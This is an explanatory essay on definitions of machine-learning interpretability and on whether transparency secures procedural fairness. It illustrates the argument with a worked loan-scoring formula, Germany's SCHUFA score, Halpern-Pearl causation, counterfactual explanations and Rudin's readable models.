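# Interpretability as knowing what caused an output, and whether transparency is enough for procedural fairness

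## A refused loan, and the terms needed to discuss it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learning model (a program whose rules a computer derives from examples) or its outputs. People disagree about which kind of understanding counts. This matters because banks, employers and parole boards use these models to make decisions about people. Those decisions also raise the older subject of procedural fairness, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Many people hope that if an organisation publishes enough about its model, the people it judges can understand its decisions and will have no complaint left about how it reached them. Both parts of that hope are open to dispute, as a small example shows.

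Suppose a bank scores everyone who applies for a loan with this formula:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

The bank lends to applicants who score 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 20 + 2 − 10 = 32, so the bank refuses her.

Anyone who has the formula can also work out what would have changed the decision. She is 18 points short. Either an income of 76 or ten years at the same address would have closed the gap. A clean payment record would have raised her score only to 42, which is not enough.

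### Where the weights come from

The numbers 0.5, 2 and −10 are weights. A computer can fit them to records of past loans, so nobody at the bank needs to have decided that a year at an address is worth 2 points. The bank assembles a table with one row for each past borrower, listing income, years at address, missed payments and whether the borrower repaid. The computer then looks for the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to what the borrowers did. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout call the result a proper linear model. To show how well such simple formulas can do, they describe one for the auction price of mature Bordeaux, which accounted for 83% of the variation in price and did better than expert wine tasters.

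Fitted weights record correlations in old data, not the reasons for them. People who have just moved may repay less often because a move tends to come with a new job or a separation. In that case, years at address is a proxy, an input that stands in for something correlated with it. It may stand in for several things at once, including youth and recent arrival in the country. The target can be a proxy too. A bank may use "missed three instalments within two years" in place of "could not afford the loan" because missed instalments are easier to record.

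Time at the current address is one of twelve criteria in a real credit score. SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on nearly the whole adult population of Germany, introduced the score in March 2026, with a range of 100 to 999 points. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, time at an address earns nothing for the first seven months, then 6 points, then more each year up to 63 in the tenth year, and 94 after twenty. The refused applicant, at exactly one year, would get 6. For comparison, having no payment disruptions earns 264 points, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA says it counts time at an address because people who have lived somewhere only a short time have a higher risk of payment difficulties. That claim describes a correlation and does not explain what the address stands in for.

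A large neural network also has weights fitted to examples, but it can have billions of them, arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The next layer does the same with those results, and so on to the output. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the bank's formula, the weight 2 is the number of points added for each year at an address. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single weight in the network. It multiplies one unit's output on the way to another unit, and its effect on the decision depends on many other weights.

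In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes two ways a model can be a "black box". Its inner workings may be unknown or inaccessible, or they may be known but too complex for a person to understand. The bank's formula in a locked drawer is the first kind, and unlocking the drawer solves the problem. A network can still be the second kind even if its owner has published every weight.

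### Two senses of transparency

The bank could be transparent in two different ways. The first, design disclosure, is to describe how it built the model: what the score is for, which past loans went into it, why it uses these three inputs and not others, who set the threshold at 50, and how often the score was wrong in tests. The second, openness of workings, is to give the applicant the formula so she can put in her own figures.

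Neither guarantees the other. A bank could publish its formula without disclosing the loans used to derive it. The applicant would then know that a year at her address is worth 2 points, but not whether good evidence supports that number. A bank with a neural network could publish a full history of the system's design, and still nobody could trace how her application led to the refusal.

Authors use the word "transparency" for both design disclosure and openness of workings. Mittelstadt uses it for how people designed, tested and govern a system, and treats the question of how the system gets from input to output as one of interpretability. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses it for something closer to openness of workings. In that account, transparency lets people see and evaluate how decisions come about, and the things to communicate include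 an algorithm's inputs and the logic by which it processes them. The list also includes the algorithm's performance, which is design disclosure, so the paper's usage doesn't fit the distinction perfectly. SCHUFA also means openness of workings when it calls its new score the world's first "completely transparent" one for credit checks, since it bases the claim on consumers being able to add up the points themselves.

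None of these writers is misusing the word. Mittelstadt grants that the field has no agreed definitions. Problems arise when someone applies an argument that works for one sense to the other. A reader assessing a claim that transparency makes decisions fair can therefore ask exactly what the organisation would have to publish.

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published score. One of them produces a separate score for mortgages, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), and ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes the additional scores as invisible. A consumer could therefore add up all twelve criteria correctly and still not have the number behind a particular refusal.

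### Explanation and justification

Suppose the applicant asks the bank why it refused her. It might reply, "You started with 20 points, gained 20 for income and 2 for your address, and lost 10 for a missed payment. That makes 32, and we lend at 50." This is an explanation, an account of how or why a particular output came about. The bank's formula allows a complete explanation. If the bank used a neural network instead, it would normally need a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

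She might accept the explanation and still ask why a year at her address should count for so little. She would then be asking for a justification, an account of why the decision is right. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is indefensible, for instance because the missed payment was another customer's. A loan officer who reviews the file might also find a good reason to refuse, such as a large debt to another lender. That debt could justify the refusal, but it would not explain it, because the formula never took it into account.

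Lee and colleagues distinguish these matters. They call communicating the rules "standards clarity" and whether people see the rules as fair and warranted "standards validity", and they treat explaining an outcome separately. Their example of an invalid standard is a loan algorithm that uses race. A bank could state such a rule clearly and apply it without error, but the rule would still be invalid. They add in a note that transparency "does not guarantee procedural fairness". It lets people judge the standard, and they may judge it to be bad.

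*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints about the new SCHUFA credit score that reached advice centres between March and May 2026. One man whose rating had fallen to "good" called the change neither transparent nor justified. These are separate complaints, because explaining the change would not have shown that it was justified. Another man asked what his home had to do with his finances, so he evidently knew that the address counted. The cases show that some people who know a criterion go on to dispute it, but vzbv selected them because they were striking and warns that they permit no conclusion about how common such complaints are.

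### Fairness of the procedure and fairness of the result

Substantive fairness is the fairness of the result, in this case whether the applicant should have got the loan. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how the bank decided. A bank that tossed coins might happen to lend to all the right people, and a careful bank will sometimes turn away someone who would have repaid. Researchers in machine learning now measure the two separately. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the input features that make a model procedurally unfair, and reports that its two methods for correcting this also made the distribution of results fairer but slightly reduced performance.

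In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of case, which differ in how much a fair procedure contributes to a just result.

Procedural justice is perfect when the right result can be defined independently of the procedure and the procedure is sure to produce it. Dividing a cake is an example, assuming that equal shares are fair. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, he will cut equally, because that gets him the largest share he can have. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much is at stake.

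A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard for the right outcome, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of rules always produces the right verdict. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. The injustice then comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than from anyone's fault.

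Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair because of how it came about. Rawls added that the procedure passes its fairness on to the outcome "only when it is actually carried out". A distribution is not fair just because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

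Lending looks most like the trial. If the right result is that people who will repay get loans, then the standard is independent of the bank's procedure, and no formula will meet it every time. The bank is worse placed than a court in one respect, because it never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The comparison with the trial casts doubt on the idea that publishing the formula ensures fairness. *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), groups the cake and the trial together as "impure" cases, in which the justice of the results determines the justice of the procedure. Taken strictly, that would make a secret formula fairer than a published one if it sorted borrowers better. Rawls is more guarded, saying that trial rules should serve the truth in a way consistent with the other ends of the law. This leaves room for things a court owes the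 defendant whatever the verdict.

One could reply that lending is a pure case after all, because there is no fact about who ought to get credit. This is plausible for some lending. A public bank with a hundred subsidised loans and a thousand equally suitable applicants might draw lots, and the losers would have no grounds to object. But Rawls's condition that the procedure must actually be carried out then applies, so a bank that publishes one formula and decides by another can't use the published one to justify its decisions.

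Psychologists study procedural fairness differently, by asking what makes people regard a procedure as fair. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies, sets out six criteria proposed by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. The right-hand column below applies them to the loan.

| Criterion | What it requires | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
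| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | Anyone with her figures scores 32, this month and next |
| Bias suppression | Freedom from bias, such as a vested interest in the outcome | Whoever set the threshold gains nothing by refusing people like her |
| Accuracy | Correct information, collected and used | Her income, address and payment record are right |
| Correctability | Some way to put flawed decisions right | If the missed payment was not hers, she can get a new decision |
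| Representativeness | Attention to the views of the groups affected | The bank heard from people who move often before it counted years at address |
| Ethicality | Conformity with personal or prevailing moral standards | Counting years at address is acceptable in the first place |

These are criteria for *perceived* fairness. In this field, as Colquitt and colleagues explain, an act counts as just if most people see it as just. A philosopher will object that most people can be wrong about this, or that a bank might win them over with a friendly letter. The list is still a useful inventory of what can go wrong, and most of its entries would also fit in a philosopher's account of fairness.

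Transparency is not on that list, though it is on others. *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation* takes six characteristics from legal studies: accuracy, consistency, impartiality, reversibility, transparency and voice. When about eighty members of the British public ranked them, transparency came fifth, ahead of only voice. A small survey about health care is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that people value transparency partly as a way to check the other characteristics.

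Openness of workings would help the applicant to check the decision. She could redo the sum and spot a wrong entry, but she might still be unable to get it changed. In one of the cases in vzbv, a consumer in Lower Saxony found that SCHUFA had the age of his address wrong. By his account, SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for and produced a registration certificate, and did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. He lacked correctability, even though he knew both the criterion and the error.

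The woman with 32 points can redo the bank's arithmetic, predict what a neighbour would score, and work out what would have got her the loan. With a neural network, she might be able to do only one of these. The first question is which of them, if any, a person must be able to do for a model to count as interpretable. A common answer is that she must understand what caused the decision. Some philosophers also argue that a bank makes its decisions procedurally fair by publishing its model's purpose, design and training process. The second question is what could still be unfair to her if the bank published everything, including the formula, the past loans, the test results and the reasons for the threshold.

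## Interpretability as knowing what caused an output

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability causally, as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". The paper surveys what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, because most engineers in the field were relying on their own intuitions about it. Other works have adopted the definition, some with different wording. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* repeats it with "human" in place of "observer". Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, write of the "causes of a prediction". Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, apply the definition to rules that assign unemployed people to training programmes.

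Miller credits the wording to a 2017 survey by the computer scientists Biran and Cotton. But the sentence that Beisbart and Räz (2022) quote from that survey in *Philosophy of science at sea* calls a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", and does not mention causes. *Explain To Decide* (2023) says Miller adapted the earlier definition, which would explain the difference. The difference matters because a person can follow every operation in the bank's loan formula and still not know whether a particular missed payment caused a particular refusal.

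### Degree, observer and understanding

The definition gives no scale for "degree". In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) offer one approach, which is to ask whether a person who starts from the same facts as the model, put in her own terms, reaches the same result. If she does so for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to her. For example, an applicant who knows how the bank treats income, but not that it counts years at an address, would be right about some of her neighbours and wrong about the rest. But this measures how well she predicts the model, and it is open to dispute whether prediction amounts to knowing causes.

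The word "observer" makes interpretability relative to a person. Tsang and colleagues point out that observers differ in background knowledge and in what they want. A data scientist may be looking for faults in a model, while a doctor wants to check that its predictions are sensible. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) bases a classification on the roles people play around a system. The bank's statistician may understand a refusal that baffles the woman it concerns, so the bank can't truthfully call its model interpretable without saying to whom.

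"Understand" is harder to define. Beisbart and Räz report that some philosophers take understanding to involve abilities beyond knowing an explanation, such as seeing what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. They also discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues, who treat a neural network as a network of causes. On their view, a causal explanation of any output already exists but is too complex for anyone to take in, so printing out the causes isn't enough. Miller similarly argues that software that displays a chain of causes to a lay user provides causal attribution, but not yet explanation.

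A short, simple rule can also fail this test. Bearth and colleagues used policy trees, which assign people to programmes by comparing a few facts about them with thresholds. To stop the assignments from depending on sensitive attributes, they first transformed the facts. The tree was just as easy to follow, but its thresholds now applied to adjusted quantities with no everyday meaning, so the researchers added a step that translated them back into the original units. They therefore distinguished the interpretability of a model's structure from the interpretability of its variables.

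### Why causes matter

One reason to put causes at the centre of interpretability is that people use their understanding of a decision to assign blame. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, note that establishing legal responsibility often requires showing "cause in fact". In one of their examples, two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, and many juries would call fire A the actual cause even though fire B was about to do the same. Similarly, if the missed payment on the loan applicant's record belongs to another customer, people have to find out whether that mistake led to the refusal before they can hold the bank responsible for refusing her by mistake.

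Correcting a decision, or getting a better one next time, also requires knowing what caused it, and acting on a correlation alone can make things worse. Suppose a bank turns down nearly everyone in a newly built block of flats because it considers how long applicants have lived at their current address. A man who notices the pattern can predict the next refusal quite well. But if he concludes that the building is the problem and advises his friends to move out, he will hurt their chances, because moving resets their time at the current address to zero.

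Explanations also matter for contesting decisions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, suggest that a decision subject will want to know whether she is being treated fairly and what she could do differently next time. They argue that research on explanation should aim at methods that make decisions easier to contest. To contest a refusal effectively, she has to know which fact or rule to challenge. If she spends a month getting the missed payment removed from her record and changes nothing else, the bank will score her at 42 and refuse her again.

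These are good reasons to want causal knowledge, though they don't show that it is all anyone needs.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened rarely want every cause. According to Miller, research on everyday explanation shows that they are asking why it happened *instead of something else*. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People often leave the foil unstated, and different foils call for different answers.

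Three questions about the refused applicant show how much an explanation depends on the foil. She has an income of 40, one year at her address and one missed payment, which give her 32 of the 50 points she needs.

The bank refused her a loan because she was 18 points short. A higher income or a longer stay would have made up the difference.

Her neighbour got a loan and she did not because the neighbour scored 20 points higher. The neighbour has an income of 60 and a clean record, which give her a score of 52. Income accounts for 10 points of the difference and the missed payment for the other 10. Years at address don't explain the different outcomes, because both women moved in a year ago.

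It lent to her two years ago but refused her now because she had moved. Two years ago she had the same income and the same missed payment, but she had lived at her old address for twelve years, which gave her 54.

All three answers are true, and they name different causes. Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer only has to identify a difference between the two cases. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions have no foil. In their view, some people simply want to know how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and need the whole chain of causes.

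Even with a foil, there are usually too many causes to list, so people select one or two. Psychologists have studied how they choose by giving people short stories and asking them to complete an "if only" sentence. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. Some participants read that he had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early, and each group tended to imagine undoing whatever was unusual in its version. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a man who was delayed by four events on his way home and arrived to find his wife unconscious. Participants overwhelmingly undid his decision to stop at a bar, the only one of the four events under his control.

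Those experiments did not involve loan applications, but if the pattern carries over, people would tend to choose the missed payment as the explanation, because it is the one unusual event in the applicant's file and most people would think she could have avoided it. A bank that wanted its explanation to sound right would mention it first, even though a clean record alone would not have got her the loan. Miller describes this selection as biased, and also observes that an explainer who wants to win trust may care more about persuading people than about conveying the true cause. Both are reasons to be wary of explanations that people merely find satisfying, particularly if the explainer also made the decision in question.

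### Where the cause lies

Anyone explaining an output must also choose how far back to look for its causes. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders and answers questions about its decisions. It labels one picture a spider because the animal has eight legs. When asked how it got to eight, it highlights the legs it counted. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training set, where almost all the animals with eight legs were labelled "spider". It didn't consider an octopus because its designers built it to classify only arthropods. Miller connects these answers to Aristotle's doctrine that a thing has several kinds of cause, including its form, the process that produced it and its purpose.

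The refusal of the loan has causes at the same levels:

- *An input.* Her income was 40. This answers the question of what about her led to the refusal, and it is the level at which she can do something herself.
- *The mechanism.* The formula gives 2 points per year at an address. If it gave 20, she would have had exactly 50. Someone checking how the model treats people who move would start here.
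- *The training data.* The computer chose the weight of 2 to fit the records of past borrowers. If recent movers among them had repaid more reliably, it would have chosen different weights. This answers the question of why the formula treats her as it does.
- *A designer's choice.* Somebody set the threshold at 50, and at 32 she would have passed. Somebody also decided to count addresses at all. People who want to know whom to hold responsible are usually asking about choices like these.

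Barbiero and colleagues count a model's inputs (or the concepts it derives from them) and its parameters as the only causes of its output. This is reasonable for direct causes, because the training data affects a loan applicant's result only through the parameters. But it leaves out the effect of the training data, which might be what a regulator most wants to know. Nobody can read that effect off the finished formula. To find out whether an applicant would have got the loan if the bank had left, say, all borrowers under 25 out of the training data, someone would have to fit the parameters again without them.

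An accurate answer at one level can be useless to a person asking about another. If she asks why the bank considers how long people have lived at their address, telling her that she has lived at hers for only one year doesn't answer her question.

### Did the missed payment cause the refusal?

Even with a formula this simple, people who agree to look only at the inputs might still disagree about what caused an output.

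*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about what caused one particular event. Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an *actual cause*, and a definition of interpretability that concerns "a decision" needs this kind of cause. The event here is the bank's refusal. Time at an address affects the refusal because the bank's computer adds 2 points for each year, though it may have no effect on whether people repay their loans.

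The standard legal test for an actual cause is the *but-for* test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. We apply it by changing one input and leaving the others alone. Either an income of 76 or ten years at her address would have brought the applicant to 50, so her income of 40 and her single year there are both causes of the refusal. A clean record would have brought her only to 42, so the missed payment is not a cause by this test.

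That may seem wrong, given that it accounted for 10 of the 18 points she lacked. The but-for test also has a well-known weakness. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so the but-for test implies that her throw was not a cause, though almost everyone thinks it was.

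Halpern and Pearl proposed a more elaborate test. They describe a situation by a set of variables and by *structural equations*, which state how the value of each variable depends on others. In the loan example, the equations are the scoring formula and the rule that the bank lends at 50. Under the version they published in 2005, the fact that a variable X has the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

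1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and values w for them, such that (a) if W had the values w, changing X from x to some other value would have prevented the outcome; and (b) if X keeps its actual value x, the outcome still occurs when any of the variables in W take their values in w, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.
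3. X is minimal. When X stands for several facts together, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

Part (a) applies the but-for test but allows other facts to be changed. To test Suzy's throw, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw, in which case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Part (b) limits these changes, because otherwise the same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause too. To distinguish the two throws, the model needs extra variables that record whose rock hit the bottle.

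Let X be the missed payment and W be years at address, with W set to five. With the missed payment, the score is 20 + 20 + 10 − 10 = 40, and the bank refuses her. Without it, the score is 50, and she gets the loan, which satisfies part (a). Part (b) holds because, with the missed payment on file, the bank refuses her both at five years (40 points) and at her actual one year (32 points). The minimality condition holds because X is a single fact. The missed payment therefore *is* a cause of the refusal under the 2005 definition. Any whole number of years from five to nine gives the same result, as does keeping her actual one year and setting her income anywhere from 56 to just under 76. The neighbour, for example, has an income of 60 and would have been refused if she had missed one payment.

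In 2015 Halpern tightened the second condition so that other variables can be held fixed only at the values they actually had. This gives the right answer for the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and if that is held fixed, the bottle doesn't break when Suzy doesn't throw. The change also makes part (b) unnecessary. In the loan case, however, the other inputs must now stay at an income of 40 and one year unless they are counted as part of the cause. Removing only the missed payment gives 42 as before, so it is not a cause by itself.

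The missed payment isn't part of a cause when paired with either her time at the address or her income. She would have got the loan with a clean payment record and five years at the address instead of one. But she would also have got it with the missed payment and ten years at the address, so changing the payment record is unnecessary and the pair isn't minimal. The same is true of the missed payment and her income.

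| Fact about the applicant | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| One year at her address | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| One missed payment | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Halpern proves two results that explain the agreement in the first two rows. Every but-for cause is a cause under every version of the definition, and the 2015 version never admits a cause that the earlier ones exclude.

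The last cell of the table depends on which values the modeller treats as possible. A causal model has to list the values that each variable can take, and a modeller might decide that incomes above 70 and stays of more than nine years are not realistic for this applicant. Then neither income nor address could have changed the decision alone, because they would bring her to at most 47 and 48 points respectively. A clean record together with five years at the address would still have reached 50, and neither change is now enough without the other. The pair is therefore minimal, so the missed payment is part of a cause under the 2015 definition, even though the bank's formula has not changed.

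Part of the difficulty comes from the threshold. The inputs to the score add up, so a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 10 points. Tsang and colleagues define a feature interaction as a case where the effect of one input depends on the state of another. The threshold creates an interaction in the decision, because a missed payment changes the decision only for people whose other points put them between 50 and 60. Whether the missed payment is a cause therefore also depends on which output one is asking about. It is a but-for cause of her scoring 32 rather than 42, whether or not it caused the refusal.

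### The nearest change that would have got her the loan

An organisation might try to avoid this argument by telling people what would have changed the result instead of naming causes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. A counterfactual explanation of the refusal might read: "We refused you a loan because your income was 40. With an income of 76, we would have lent to you." The method only requires trying inputs and seeing what the model returns, so it can be used on both neural networks and simple formulas.

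Many changes would have got the applicant her loan, and the method looks for the smallest. It searches for the inputs x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, f(x′) is the model's output on the altered inputs, and y′ is the output she wants, which is 50. The squared term is a penalty for missing that target. If her inputs don't change, the penalty is λ × 18², or 324λ. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered inputs and the real ones. In practice one starts with a small λ and raises it until the penalty is large enough that the best solution gives an output acceptably close to 50. The resulting x′ achieves this with the least change to her inputs.

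The result then depends on d, because someone has to decide how many years at an address count as the same size of change as a thousand euros of income. The simplest choice is to add up the raw changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, so that a change counts as large if it is large compared with how much that input typically varies in the data. The table applies both methods to the applicant, with invented figures for the typical variation.

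| How the bank measures distance | Nearest change that reaches 50 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, income in thousands of euros | Clean record and five years at address | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Plain sum, income in tens of thousands | Clean record and an income of 56 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| Divided by typical variation: income 24, years 3, missed payments 1 | Income of 76 | 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 |
| Divided by typical variation: income 12, years 8, missed payments 1 | Ten years at address | 9 ÷ 8 = 1.125 |

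The applicant and the formula are the same in all these rows. The first and second rows differ only in the units the bank uses for income, and the third and fourth differ only in who the bank's other customers are. Dividing by typical variation removes the problem of units, but it fails if more than half of the bank's customers have never missed a payment. The typical variation of missed payments is then zero, and someone at the bank has to choose another number to divide by.

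The first two rows also include the missed payment, even though the but-for test had ruled it out as a cause. Someone who reads "with a clean record and five years at your address, we would have lent to you" will naturally take both facts to be causes of the refusal. The choice of distance therefore settles the argument about causes, and the applicant never sees that choice.

Wachter and colleagues knew that a single nearest change might not be the most useful one, and recommended giving people several. With all four rows in front of her, the applicant could pick a change she is able to make. But having several options doesn't help when one change causes another. The formula treats income and address as separate inputs, although in her life they are connected. Suppose she finds a job that pays 76, but in another city. Her income now earns her 38 points, and her years at address fall to zero.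 She scores 20 + 38 + 0 − 10 = 48, and the bank refuses her again, even though it told her truthfully that an income of 76 would have been enough.

### What the weights leave open

People can disagree about what caused an output even when the model is much easier to understand than a large neural network. Everyone in this example knows every weight and the threshold, and can do the arithmetic in their head, but they disagree about which alternatives to compare with what happened.

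Halpern doubts that anyone could show one definition of causation to be the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Halpern and Pearl had already accepted that their answers depend on the modeller's choice of variables. They saw this as an advantage because it moves the dispute to which model better represents what people care about, and they observe that lawyers argue about this all the time. Halpern (2008) went further in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluding that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". He added a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. Whether the missed payment caused the refusal may then depend on whether a stay of five years is normal for someone like her. The weights in the formula don't determine this, and five years might be normal for a woman of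 fifty but not for a student.

The causal definition is still useful. For most purposes the but-for test is the sensible place to start, because people usually want to know whether a given fact made the difference. But when a bank claims that its applicants can understand the cause of a decision, the claim is not definite until the bank specifies which cause it means and what it is comparing the actual case with. If the missed payment really was another customer's, the bank could accurately tell the applicant that its mistake made no difference to this refusal. But if her income stays the same and the bank leaves the mistake on file, the mistake will make the difference between approval and refusal from her fifth year at the address until her tenth.

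## Rival definitions: predicting the model, reading its parts, serving a purpose

Some definitions of interpretability leave out causes and require only that a person can predict what a model will do. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's *Interpretability* paraphrases this as being able to "consistently predict the model's result", which drops the requirement of speed.

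This definition's great advantage is that it is easy to test. Kim and colleagues tried it in a small pilot study of a method that summarises a large collection of pictures by picking out a few typical and a few unusual ones. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants assigned a new picture to one of them. They got 87.5% right when they saw both typical and unusual pictures from each group, 75% with typical pictures only, and about 55% with either a random selection or the whole collection. Guessing would have given 17%. Participants answered fastest when they saw only typical pictures, and the definition gives no way to weigh that speed against the lower accuracy.

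The study had only four participants, a limitation Jitkrittum (2017) raised when presenting the paper to a reading group. Anyone who already knew what a kit fox looks like could also have answered without the method.

### Predicting without knowing the cause, and the reverse

A person can predict a model's output from a variable the model doesn't use. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a formula that includes race can imitate such a model fairly well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted such a formula to COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies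 that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with the other inputs. If she is right, someone with ProPublica's formula could predict many COMPAS scores and still be wrong about what caused them.

A stricter test would expose some of these mistakes. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tests. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and must say how the input would have to change to get a different one. A person who wrongly thinks a model uses race might do well at forward simulation, but would fail at counterfactual simulation if she proposed changing only the defendant's race.

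The choice of test cases matters too. The man who predicts a refusal whenever an applicant lives in a newly built block of flats will do well as long as the tester shows him typical tenants. But a tenant with an income of 100 and a clean record who has just moved in scores 20 + 50 + 0 − 0 = 70, and the man would wrongly predict a refusal.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. A clerk takes the refused applicant's file and tries different incomes. The network still refuses her at 75 and accepts her at 76, so the clerk knows that her income of 40 was a but-for cause of the refusal. Next comes her neighbour, with an income of 60 and no missed payments. The clerk can't say what will happen, because he has learned nothing about how much a clean record counts. (The bank will lend to her.)

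### Following the calculation and reading the parts

Predictions concern only what comes out of a model. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work on contrastive questions Miller uses) looks inside. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* he separates three properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent:

- *Simulatability.* A person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
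- *Decomposability.* Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency.* People understand how the training procedure behaves, and can prove, for instance, that it will always settle on a single solution.

The bank's formula has all three, at least if the bank fitted it by a standard method such as least squares and no input duplicates the others. But changing the formula can remove one and leave the others. If the bank renamed the inputs A, B and C, the applicant could still do the sum, but she wouldn't know what the inputs meant. If the formula had 5,000 clearly named inputs, she could look up what any one was worth, but she couldn't do the whole sum in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that linear formulas, lists of rules and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and that very large ones may be less transparent than a compact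 neural network.

Reading a model's parts is most useful when one of them is wrong. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients might lose the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who saw a negative weight next to "asthma" would have reason to question it, even if she had never tried to predict the model's output.

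Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton's example is the association between flu and vaccination, which may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model includes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people get vaccinated. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5% and 10%. The vaccine helps both groups, but 170 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 140 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model that considers only vaccination will therefore add 3 percentage points of risk for being vaccinated. If the model also includes age group, it will subtract 7.5 points. Each weight is correct for its own model, but someone who read the first as a fact about vaccines would wrongly conclude that they raise the risk of flu. The bank's 2 points per year at an address might likewise shrink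 or change sign if the bank added age to the formula.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanations as separate from all three kinds of transparency. They may give useful information without showing how a model works. He observes that people have none of the three, and that for all we know, they decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. By these definitions, the bank would not make its decisions more transparent by going back to loan officers.

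### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin wants organisations to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She thinks interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, because the needs of different fields vary too much. Usually, though, designers limit an interpretable model's form to make it useful to someone or to fit what experts know. They might allow only a few inputs, or require that the predicted risk never fall as the number of past offences rises.

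One of her examples uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A man of 19 with no record can see that the rules predict his arrest only because of his age and sex, and he may well object. He is also less exposed to clerical errors than he would be under COMPAS. If clerks get 1% of 130 entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin notes that some people regard such errors as a kind of procedural unfairness, because two identical defendants might get different decisions.

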